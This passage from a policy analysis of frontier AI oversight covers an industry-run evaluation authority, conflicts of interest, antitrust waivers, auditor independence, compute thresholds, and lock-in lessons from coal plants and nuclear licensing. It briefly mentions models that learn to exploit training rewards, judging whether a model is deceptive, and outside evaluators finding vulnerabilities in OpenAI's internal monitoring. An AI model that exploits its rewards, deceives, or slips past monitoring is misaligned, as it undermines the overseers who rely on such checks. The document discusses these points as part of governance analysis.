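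Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, have both been considered for scientific adviser to the industry's authority. Both know the subject very well. But if Barnes were appointed, METR could seek approval as an auditor from a body that its own chief executive advises, and Christiano would have ties to a developer, a government tester and the authority. Because the field has so few experts, it may be impossible to avoid every conflict of interest, so the rules for disclosing them and stepping aside matter a great deal.

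The planners don't expect to evaluate Meta or many open-source developers in the first round. But the Authority would write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, and a developer whose models reached them could come under its standards later. This is the part of the plan most likely to entrench incumbents, because three companies would decide when a competitor has become dangerous enough to need their auditors, possibly before that competitor has any vote.

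### How it differs from FINRA

FINRA has powers that the planned Authority lacks. Most American brokers who deal with the public have to join it, and it can fine or expel them. The SEC approves most changes to FINRA's rules and hears appeals from brokers FINRA has punished. Small firms elect three members of FINRA's board, so the largest brokers can't fill every industry seat.

Ramzanali and Lenhart object to an AI version without a law and a public agency behind it. Their objection applies even more to the latest plan, which has dropped the federal oversight its founders once wanted. In July, when a regulator with government backing still seemed possible, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that design choices would determine whether such a body worked.

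The three companies could copy some of FINRA's design without waiting for Congress. They could reserve seats for smaller and open-weight developers, publish draft rules for comment, and have someone independent hear appeals. They couldn't force a competitor to join. They also couldn't stop one of the three from leaving after an unwelcome finding unless a contract or law penalized leaving.

The White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities also relies on self-regulation. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list its signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that its four points focus on independent audits and internal controls. OpenAI presents its four embedded assessors as part of keeping this commitment.

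The joint commitment now has dates. On December 6, Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) that the companies would hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews. These dates make it much easier to check whether the companies act. But each company will still, like Enron, hire its own auditors.

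### Amodei's antitrust waiver

Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Competitors that agree to delay a product are usually restraining trade, however good their reasons, so a company's lawyers might advise against even a sensible agreement to wait until everyone had better safeguards.

Developers can already cooperate on a good deal without an antitrust waiver. Under a 2004 American law, the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act, courts must weigh the benefits of an organisation's standards work against the harm to competition. The law also limits the damages for organisations that notify the government. But that protection covers the organisation, not the participating companies, and it excludes agreements on prices or on dividing up a market. A waiver would therefore matter more for agreements about the pace of development than for writing a common test.

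Antitrust law also protects people whom a self-regulator treats badly. In 1959 the New York Stock Exchange told its members to cut their private telephone lines to Harold Silver, a Texas broker who wasn't a member, and wouldn't tell him why. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) the Supreme Court ruled for Silver, partly because no public agency could review what the Exchange had done.

Companies can also use safety standards against competitors. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association considered approving plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its model code, which many state and local governments adopt as law. Makers of steel pipe raised a real question about toxic smoke from burning plastic, but they won the vote by recruiting 230 people to join the association and oppose the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. A plastic-pipe maker sued and won a verdict, which the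 Supreme Court let stand in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988).

A broad waiver could prevent a new AI developer from bringing this kind of lawsuit just as the Authority started writing rules for that developer. A narrow waiver could cover only listed subjects, such as a shared limit on how fast companies automate their own research, and expire after a year or two. It could also require a public record of every agreement and still let excluded competitors sue. These limits would address part of Gomez's complaint about a cartel.

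### Private auditors with public licences

Some proposals would let private organisations do the testing while a government decides which organisations are qualified to do it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that the government authorise and oversee private bodies that certify developers. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would get some protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

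The legal protection that comes with certification might attract many developers, but it could also raise a new barrier. A large company could buy certification, while a small competitor that couldn't afford it would face the full risk of a lawsuit. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes making developers buy oversight from licensed private regulators that compete for their business. Competition could make these regulators quicker and more inventive, or it could make them lenient, as it seems to have done with credit rating agencies.

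*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that offers a way around this. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the state instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of their measurements.

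Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Under the new one, they were 80% less likely to report that emissions were within the limit when they weren't, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things together, so it didn't isolate the effect of payment. A second auditor can also repeat a smoke measurement more easily than a judgement about whether a model is deceptive. But a central fund and random assignment would be easy to copy, and AI developers could pay into the fund without choosing who examined them.

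### What a newcomer would face

The table compares how each arrangement would treat a new developer that had just trained its first frontier model.

| Arrangement | Access to evaluators | Cost and delay | Say in the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers invite outsiders | It has to persuade a few busy organisations to take it on | It sets its own budget and timetable | It chooses its own tests, but customers and officials may expect what the leaders do |
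| The government tests | One agency could serve everyone, if it has enough staff | Up to 30 days before release, plus the risk of a forced withdrawal | It has little chance to influence unpublished criteria |
| Industry runs an authority | It depends on auditors that the Authority approves | Nobody has announced fees or time limits | The founders write the first standards, and membership is undecided |

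For a well-funded newcomer, finding evaluators could be harder than paying them. Apollo's work at OpenAI will take six people four months, or two years of one person's time. At an assumed salary of $300,000 a year, that comes to $600,000, a small fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. But those six people can't work for a newcomer during that time, and OpenAI can offer them more interesting models. A public agency or a central fund could reserve some of their time for smaller companies.

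A delay would hurt a developer with one model more than a developer with several. If a newcomer's only model stays competitive for six months, a 30-day wait would use up about a sixth of that time. An incumbent can keep earning money from its other models while it waits. Anthropic spent 19 days without its best models, and a company with nothing else to sell might not have survived that.

Open-weight models are easier to check after release than closed ones, because anyone with enough computing power can test them, retrain them and publish the results without the developer's permission. They are also harder to control, because nobody can recall the copies. That is a good reason to test a very capable open-weight model before release, and to make the criteria clear enough that its developer knows in advance what would prevent release.

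This also makes it hard to judge the Authority's plan to start without most open-source developers. They would avoid the early costs of testing but have no part in writing standards that could later determine whether they may publish their weights. This would affect American developers most. A Chinese developer could ignore the Authority entirely, and American companies could still download that developer's models.

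### Who knows enough to judge a model

The leading developers' best argument for controlling evaluations is that nobody else understands the models well enough. Their researchers see how a model changes during training, know which rewards it learned to exploit, and can draw out abilities an outsider would miss. An agency that wrote the tests without them could spend a year measuring the wrong thing. Hassabis made a version of this argument when he said a standards body would need world-class technical talent.

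Some of this is true, and it's a good reason for developers to help write the tests, but not for them to approve the results. Outsiders can learn a lot about a system once they get inside the company, as the National Academy's panel did with Bell's network.

METR and Redwood Research had only three weeks in the summer of 2026 to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring, but METR still reported vulnerabilities in the system it examined. METR also investigated the Hugging Face incident. In November, it reported that Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development significantly, and NPR found that this had alarmed people in the field. Evaluators who relied on what companies chose to announce would have had trouble doing any of this.

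In these examples, a few very skilled people worked with companies that agreed to let them in. The examples don't show that a government could quickly train hundreds of evaluators, or that a less cooperative developer would give them what they needed. Evaluators who spend months inside one company may also come to share its assumptions or, as Karpf fears, hope to work there. OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which could help if the periods are long enough.

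Evaluators also need access after their first report. OpenAI told METR that it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its current monitoring system, but METR said it hadn't evaluated that claim. When testing is by invitation, METR can check the repairs only if OpenAI lets it back in.

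## Who is exempted and who is supported: power plants and compute thresholds

Most rules for frontier AI exempt small developers so that safety duties don't keep newcomers out of the market. Electricity regulation shows how much it matters who is exempted and whether newcomers also get support. American clean air law exempted existing power plants, while German law guaranteed newcomers a price for renewable electricity.

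### Old power plants and the Clean Air Act

The Clean Air Act of 1970, which set the deadlines for cars, also limited sulphur dioxide from large new coal boilers, which make the steam in a power plant. In 1977 Congress began requiring permits for new boilers, and large ones that sold electricity had to remove up to 90% of the sulphur dioxide their coal would otherwise have released. In practice their owners had to install scrubbers, which clean the exhaust gas. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites official estimates that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25 million to $150 million to install and up to $2 million a year to run.

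Existing boilers were exempt from these federal limits unless their owners substantially modified them. Members of Congress expected the exemption to fade as old plants closed after about 30 years. Senator Howard Baker thought most of the 200 coal plants then over 20 years old would shut within 5 to 20 years. But more than 40% of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still running in 2018.

The exemption gave owners a reason to keep old boilers. If a new boiler would save its owner $5 million a year in fuel and repairs, but its scrubber would cost $10 million a year to finance and run, the owner would do better to keep patching up the old one. A thorough rebuild would risk ending the exemption.

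The published version of the study, *Still Your Grandfather’s Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), estimates that the exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, and increased its operating time by about 1,150 hours a year. These figures imply that about 1.6% of exempt boilers retired each year instead of 4%. If both rates stayed constant, 62% of boilers would last another 30 years with the exemption and 29% without it.

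The researchers compared exempt boilers with regulated ones, controlling for boiler characteristics and state rules. That can't remove every difference between old and new plants, and the estimates changed between versions. The 2022 version put the effect on retirement at 1.5 points and the damage from extra pollution at $65 billion for 1998 alone. The published version puts the damage at no more than $2.5 billion a year. The finding that old plants lasted longer is therefore much firmer than the estimate of the damage. Bialek and colleagues report that *Vintage differentiated regulations and plant survival*, a study of coal plants in 31 countries, similarly found later retirement where the rules for old and new plants differed more.

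The exemption had less effect in states that set their own strict rules for old plants. Congress also compensated owners without encouraging them to keep old plants open. A 1990 law gave existing plants free permits to emit sulphur dioxide, and owners kept receiving the permits even after a plant closed.

### Germany's guaranteed price

In 1990 the German parliament required utilities to buy renewable electricity at 90% of the retail price. Wesche and Hendriks report that several earlier proposals had failed, and that this one passed while the government was preoccupied with reunification. Few people expected much from it. In 1994 the environment minister, Angela Merkel, thought Germany would probably never get more than 4% of its electricity from renewables.

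The share was 3.6% in 1990 and 44.6% in 2022. The guaranteed price made onshore wind turbines worth building. In 1997 the utilities persuaded the government to propose lower payments, but environmental groups, farmers, metalworkers and churches protested, and parliament rejected the proposal. A new law in 2000 fixed the payments for 20 years, at rates that depended on how mature each technology was.

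This helped people with little capital. A farmer who put up a turbine didn't have to find a customer or underbid a utility, and could show a bank 20 years of predictable income. By 2004 four large utilities had captured 90% of the wholesale electricity market, yet the incumbent utilities produced only 6.5% of renewable electricity in 2010. Most of the rest came from households, farmers, municipal utilities and independent project developers, so the law helped change who built power plants in Germany as well as what they built.

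Outside developments helped the policy. The worldwide cost of electricity from large solar plants fell by 85% between 2010 and 2020, and the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima weakened support for nuclear power, the main alternative to coal. The policy was expensive. The surcharge on electricity bills that paid for it rose from 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2009 to 6.24 cents in 2014. It protected people who generated electricity but not the companies that made their equipment, and many German solar manufacturers went bankrupt when cheaper Chinese panels arrived.

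From 2017 the government replaced the fixed payments for larger projects with auctions, which Wesche and Hendriks say suited big companies. A bidder must pay for planning before it knows whether it will win, and a large company can spread that risk over many sites. The government tried to protect small bidders by letting citizens' energy companies enter the wind auctions without a permit and take longer to build. These companies won more than 90% of the capacity in 2017, but established developers had organised many of them, and Germany suspended the permit exemption the next year.

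### Where the compute lines are

Compute thresholds reverse the American power plant rule, because they mostly exempt newcomers. The main thresholds differ in how they define a small developer.

| Rule | Training compute | Size test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for systemic risk | More than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | None |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | More than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
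| California's vetoed SB 1047 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | At least $100 million in computing costs for the model |
| Michigan's proposed HB 4668 | None | Over $5 million in computing costs for the model, and over $100 million for all the developer's models in 12 months |

The EU has no revenue test, so its rules cover a start-up with no sales if it trains a large enough model. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It can then argue under *Article 52* of the AI Act that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk despite its size. Lighter duties, such as having a copyright policy, begin at around 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

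California and New York now use the same thresholds, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois adopted them too. The revenue test doesn't exempt smaller companies from every duty, because some of California's duties apply to all developers above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that a draft federal law would be more generous to smaller companies, because it adds a revenue threshold for those developers too.

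New York's legislature first chose a test based on spending $100 million a year on computing. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains that Governor Hochul's amendments replaced it with the revenue test. A laboratory that raises billions from investors but has little revenue can afford a safety team, and its models may be as dangerous as anyone's, but it now escapes the heavier duties until its revenue reaches the threshold.

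### Estimating training compute

A language model learns by predicting text, which it processes in pieces called tokens. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore give this approximation for many large language models:

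training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, that comes to 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion, or 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. This is well above the EU threshold but only about a third of the American one. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is almost exactly this size. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that its training took 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

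Developers have to count the computation they use for later training and for generating private training data toward the threshold. They can leave out failed experiments and safety tests, which is sensible, since testing a model more thoroughly shouldn't bring a company closer to the threshold.

The Commission's figures can also be used to estimate the cost of training a model at each threshold. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second. If it runs at half that speed, 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, training would cost about $11 million at the EU threshold and about $112 million at the American one. These estimates are rough but plausible. By the same method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch AI puts at 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, would have cost about $40 million to train, and Amodei has said that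 it cost a few tens of millions.

### Whom the lines catch

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, from 12 developers. The developers included France's Mistral, several Chinese companies and the Saudi oil company Aramco, as well as the American leaders. Only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and Epoch AI called the estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative.

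Other counts differ. CSIS reported that in May 2026 Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10<sup>26</sup> (Grok 3, Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5). Yet Epoch AI's earlier list put GPT-4.5 below that threshold, at 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so Epoch AI has to infer much of it from test scores. Those estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

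Both counts are probably too low for December 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. Each developer trains several models, so there are fewer developers. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) listed seven companies with frontier models in May: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. Probably about five of them have trained a model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and earn over $500 million a year.

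The American laws mainly apply to incumbents, which is evidence against the claim that they entrench incumbents by burdening challengers. A new company can train its first models, sell them and raise money before the heavier duties apply. New coal boilers in 1978 and small app makers under Europe's privacy law faced the heavier duties from the start.

The EU threshold fits the entrenchment argument better. Mistral is one of the few European companies trying to compete with the American leaders, and Epoch AI estimates that the first Mistral Large model took 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, just over the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. But a challenger near the threshold can fail for other reasons. The American start-up Inflection trained a model with almost exactly 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, then lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024, more than a year before the EU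 duties took effect.

### Compliance as a share of training cost

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects compliance to cost "a small fraction of the overall cost of development" but gives no figure. Firm estimates are scarce, partly because the laws are new and developers would have done some of the testing anyway.

A rough calculation shows where he is likely to be right. Suppose a developer spends $3 million a year on staff and outside testers and trains one large model a year. The table compares this with the $20 million-a-year programme from the earlier example of fixed costs.

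| Computing cost of the model | Compliance at $3 million | Compliance at $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| $11 million (EU line) | 27% | 182% |
| $112 million (American line) | 2.7% | 18% |
| $1 billion | 0.3% | 2% |

These shares overstate the whole burden, because developers also pay for salaries, data and failed experiments. A company small enough to worry about an $11 million model would also be unlikely to run a $20 million testing programme. Still, any given compliance cost is a ten times larger share at the EU threshold than at the American one.

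The revenue test limits the burden further. At $500 million in revenue, the cheaper programme costs 0.6% of revenue and the more expensive one 4%. A 4% cost may be noticeable, but it would hardly keep a well-funded developer out of the market. Illinois will require large developers to have annual independent audits from January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, which will add to the cost.

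The claim that compliance costs protect the leaders is therefore weak for the American laws but more plausible for the EU, especially if officials expect every company to test as thoroughly as OpenAI. The Commission seems aware of this. In its guidelines, it promises "particular consideration" to companies that had no model above the threshold when the rules began, so that they can release one on time. But a newcomer still depends on officials' goodwill, whereas a revenue test would give it a definite answer.

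### Models that stay under the line

A developer can also avoid the duties by using less computation. DeepSeek did so with V3, the base of the R1 model that alarmed American investors in January 2025. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so for its 14.8 trillion training tokens the formula gives about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a third of the EU threshold.

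Another way is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". The Commission doesn't count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total. A company could therefore train a teacher with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and use it to produce a capable student with 10<sup>24</sup>. The teacher might fall under the rules, but the student would be far below the compute threshold.

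Efficient training helps newcomers, who spend less on both chips and compliance. But incumbents can use the same methods, and they have the best models to distil from. Exempting models trained with less compute also weakens the safety case for the rule. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk. Sexton notes that the California and New York laws give regulators no such power. CSIS describes two alternatives that lawmakers considered. An early version of New York's bill covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in computing, and a California proposal would have let the attorney general ask the legislature to cover smaller developers. Neither became law. Designation makes the rules less predictable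 for newcomers, but it lets officials regulate an unusually dangerous small model while leaving most others alone.

### Duties for those who adapt a model

Many new companies start from someone else's model instead of training their own. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. For Llama 3.1-405B, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or $14 million at the prices above. Few companies spend that much on a modification, and the Commission says few modifications currently reach the threshold.

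If the original developer keeps its training compute secret and the modifier can't estimate it, the limit for a model above the EU line drops to 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. As a side effect, an incumbent can lower the limit for those who build on its model by not disclosing its compute, although this would rarely matter today.

American law is less clear on this point. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the California and New York definitions add up the computation used for initial training and later modifications. If officials include the original developer's computation, a start-up that lightly adapts a very large open-weight model could count as a frontier developer. It still would not face the heavier duties until its revenue passed $500 million.

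The EU has a separate exemption for open-source developers. If anyone can use, change and share their model for free, they don't have to prepare some of the technical documents required of others. They lose the exemption if the model poses a systemic risk, if they charge for commercial use, or if they require customers with many users to get a special licence. An open-source start-up can therefore lose its exemption by adopting one of the usual ways of making money from free software.

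### Growing past a line that doesn't move

Any threshold gives a company a reason to stay just below it. In France, many labour rules begin when a company has 50 employees. The economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in 2016 that unusually many French companies stopped growing at 49 employees.

AI developers are less likely to do this if they want to stay competitive. Epoch AI's projection assumes that the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold each year. At that rate, a developer would go from the EU threshold to the American one in about 18 months. A company that wants to rival OpenAI can't keep its models small, though a specialised company with modest ambitions might.

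Large companies could also try to use small ones as fronts, as German wind developers did. California guards against this by counting the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so a subsidiary of Google can't claim to be a start-up.

A larger problem is that a fixed compute threshold applies to smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. If prices fell by 30% a year, the cost of training a model at the EU threshold would drop from $11 million to about $5.5 million in two years. Epoch AI projects that more than 200 notable models will exceed even the higher American threshold by the start of 2030. An exemption meant for all but a few very large companies could then exclude many of the companies it was supposed to protect.

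The European Commission acknowledges in its *General FAQ* that it must adjust the EU threshold when technology makes this necessary. In February 2026, a review was among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission hadn't committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about to cross the threshold. California's technology department must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

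Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP today can be more dangerous than one trained with that much in 2023. Raising the threshold would spare small companies, but it would also exempt some of these more dangerous models.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating each large AI company as a whole, much as American law regulates banks and insurers, instead of model by model. That would keep the burden on companies that can afford it even as computing gets cheaper. It would still miss a small company with a very efficient and dangerous model, so it would work best alongside a power like the EU's to designate exceptions.

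### Extra time for existing models

One part of the EU's rules does resemble the exemption for old power plants. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 111*, developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Developers of newer models had to comply from the start, although the Commission couldn't impose fines until August 2026. From August 2026 to August 2027, a newcomer can therefore be fined over its first model while an incumbent still has time to bring an older one into compliance.

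The Commission's guidelines give such models extra time "throughout their entire lifecycle", so a developer could apparently keep improving a model from early 2025 without losing the extra time. American power plant owners had less freedom, since a substantial modification could end their exemption. The guidelines also excuse developers from retraining old models where that would be impossible or too burdensome.

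But this exemption is unlikely to have a similar effect. It lasts two years, while the one for coal boilers had no end date. Developers also replace their models far more often than utilities replace boilers, because customers soon want something better. Few companies will keep selling a 2025 model just to postpone paperwork.

The AI Act treats other AI systems more like old boilers. Its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will generally apply to a system already in use only if its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but private companies have no such deadline. An employer with an old screening system will therefore have a reason not to redesign it, even if doing so would make it fairer.

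### Public computing for newcomers

An exemption removes a cost, but it doesn't give a newcomer the $112 million needed to reach the American compute threshold. German law exempted farmers from rules for utilities and also gave them an income. The closest equivalent for AI newcomers is public computing programmes, but most provide much less computing power than frontier training requires.

The EU lets start-ups and small companies use public supercomputers for free. In 2025 its fast-track route offered up to 50,000 chip-hours, worth about $100,000 at $2 an hour. That is less than 1% of what it takes to train a model at the EU's compute threshold. Companies could apply separately for more. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in 2024, mainly for researchers and teachers. Nvidia and Microsoft were among its largest donors, so the pilot also introduced new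 users to the incumbents' products.

Even a national supercomputer would struggle to train a frontier model. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. A company using all of them at half their top speed would need about 43 days to reach the EU compute threshold and 14 months to reach the American one. After 14 months the model would be out of date, and nobody else in the country could have used the machine during that time.

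California's SB 53 included both support and an exemption. It set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research and innovation, but made that work, unlike the law's safety duties, depend on money in a later budget.

Public computing is more useful for adapting models. The EU's 50,000 chip-hours provide about 9 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which is 0.2% of what Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B but enough to train that model further on a good deal of specialised text. That is far below the one-third limit, so the newcomer wouldn't take on the original developer's duties. This is probably AI's closest equivalent to a farmer with a wind turbine, since someone with little capital can add a small piece to a system that larger companies built. But it depends on those companies continuing to publish their models, and it doesn't produce a frontier competitor.

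Newcomers would also need customers. German law provided them for new electricity producers by requiring utilities to buy their power. Governments could similarly promise to buy AI services from smaller developers, as Britain once paid steamship companies to carry its mail. But electricity from a farmer is as good as electricity from a large utility, while a weaker AI model may do a job badly, so officials would have to judge quality. They would also have to decide whether more companies at the frontier are worth paying for if each one adds to the danger. They could at least make safety testing a condition of the contract and pay for it, so that a small developer gained both a customer and a safety record.

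## Whether interim rules fix one technical approach

Even if new companies enter the AI industry and public agencies take over its rules, everyone could keep building the same kind of model. The nuclear power industry similarly settled early on one type of reactor. American regulators wrote detailed safety rules for that type and didn't offer a licensing path designed for all reactor types until 2026.

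### How light water won

Most nuclear power plants use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the fuel. In the 1950s engineers were also developing reactors cooled by gas, heavy water, liquid sodium and molten salt. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* says gas-cooled reactors at first seemed likely to dominate.

Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) attributes the success of light water reactors to increasing returns, which means that a technology gets better or cheaper as more people use it. Whichever technology gets ahead can then win, even if another would have done better with the same experience. Cowan argues that light water got its head start from the US Navy and won despite its reputation as an inferior technology.

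The Navy wanted a compact reactor for submarines. It put a water-cooled reactor in the *Nautilus* and a sodium-cooled one in the *Seawolf*. After trouble with leaks in the *Seawolf*, it replaced that reactor with a water-cooled one. This was a sensible choice for a submarine, but a power station doesn't need a compact reactor.

When the government wanted a civilian plant quickly, the Navy's team adapted an aircraft carrier's reactor design. According to Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*, construction at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, began within months, and the plant was running less than four years later. Milton Shaw, who led the team, took charge of the government's reactor development in 1964. General Electric and Westinghouse, which had both built naval reactors, sold about a dozen civilian plants at fixed prices in the 1960s. They lost heavily on them but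 gained customers and experience.

To see why experience matters so much, suppose each doubling in the number of plants built cuts a design's cost by 15%. If the first light-water plant costs $100 million, the eighth costs about $61 million. A rival design whose first plant costs $80 million would be cheaper at every stage and would reach about $49 million by its eighth. But a utility choosing between the eighth light-water plant and the first rival plant compares $61 million with $80 million. It has no reason to pay more for the rival design so that other utilities can later buy it for less.

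In practice, American light-water plants became more expensive from the late 1960s, as they grew larger and safety requirements increased. The advantage of experience came more from trained operators, established suppliers and officials who understood the design than from lower costs.

### Licensing rules for one kind of reactor

The Atomic Energy Commission issued its basic licensing rules, known as Part 50, in 1956. Many of the detailed requirements came later, when most orders were already for light-water reactors. In 1971, after experiments raised doubts about emergency cooling, the commission adopted interim criteria that limited the temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel to 2,300 degrees Fahrenheit in an accident. A permanent rule lowered the limit to 2,200 degrees in 1974.

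The rule made sense for light-water reactors, which hold uranium pellets in such tubes. But some molten-salt reactors dissolve the fuel in the coolant and have no tubes, so the rule can't be used to judge them. The interim measure led to a stricter permanent one, as supporters of sequencing would hope, but the permanent rule was still written for reactors with fuel in tubes.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over licensing, says that developers of other designs had to seek exemptions from requirements based on light-water reactors. Kairos Power did get permission under the old rules, in December 2023, to build a test reactor cooled by molten salt. But such a company had to show that its reactor was safe and also explain why parts of the rulebook didn't apply, while paying for the NRC's time.

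But the old rules weren't the only reason reviews were expensive. NuScale, which designed a small light-water reactor, spent about $500 million preparing for its design review.

Congress ordered a new licensing framework in 2019 because many newer reactor designs didn't fit the existing one, according to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026). The NRC issued the new framework, Part 53, in March 2026, and it took effect on April 29. Applicants can use it for any kind of reactor. It relies more on risk analysis and on the safety a plant achieves, and less on equipment that the regulator specifies in advance. The NRC expects it to make licensing faster and cheaper. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) notes that it is optional, so companies can still use the older rules.

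The NRC finished its neutral rule almost two years before the deadline, but 70 years after Part 50. Even a neutral rule leaves light-water reactors with an advantage, because a risk analysis is more convincing when it draws on decades of operating records.

K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes Part 53 as part of a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's rules that President Trump ordered. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path* describes a companion proposal that would let applicants rely on earlier approvals and tests by the Energy Department or the military. The proposal could help establish a safety record for unfamiliar designs. It could also let the military's needs influence which civilian reactors succeed, as they did in the 1950s.

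### What AI rules assume

The leading AI developers train a large general-purpose model, test what it can do, and then add restraints. Each of the main interim measures assumes this order to some extent.

Compute thresholds work reasonably well if danger comes from a single large model, but less well if it comes from a system that combines hundreds of small models, each far below the threshold. They also apply regardless of how safe a design is. If two developers each use 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and one of them can prove that its system will never take certain actions, both cross the same threshold and face the same duties.

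Most evaluations involve asking a language model questions or giving an agent a task and some tools, so they don't transfer easily to a program that outputs only DNA sequences or controls a chemical plant. A test can show that a model did something dangerous, or that skilled people failed to make it do so. An evaluator who accepts only these kinds of evidence would not accept a proof.

Of the interim measures, safety frameworks assume most strongly that a finished model will need restraints. For example, Anthropic added filters and tighter security to Claude Opus 4 after testing it. A developer whose system couldn't represent the biology behind a weapon at all would have few safeguards to describe.

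The European code of practice favors familiar designs more directly. A developer can skip outside evaluation if it shows that its new model is about as safe as, or safer than, one it has already assessed. This saves effort when a company makes a small change to an existing model, but a company with an unfamiliar design has nothing to compare it with and must do the full assessment.

Still, AI rules are much less prescriptive than Part 50. California lets developers choose their own safeguards, so a developer could base its framework on mathematical proof. The safety cases that OpenAI describes are even more flexible, because a structured argument can use any sound evidence. If regulators adopted safety cases, these could become AI's version of Part 53. The assumption about large models lies mainly in the thresholds and in what evaluators know how to test.

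Two recent papers have terms for how such assumptions could last. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) use "governance lock-in" for regulation so narrow that it gives companies no incentive to build fundamentally different systems. Their example is environmental rules that cover AI's direct effects, such as electricity use, but neglect its wider ones. They add that a dominant design influences industry standards, teaching and research priorities, which biases both engineers and policymakers towards systems that need a lot of computing power. Safety rules could cause similar lock-in if they assess only how well a developer has restrained its model. But the paper's evidence is a literature review with six illustrative interviews, and it doesn't show that any rule moved money away from an alternative.

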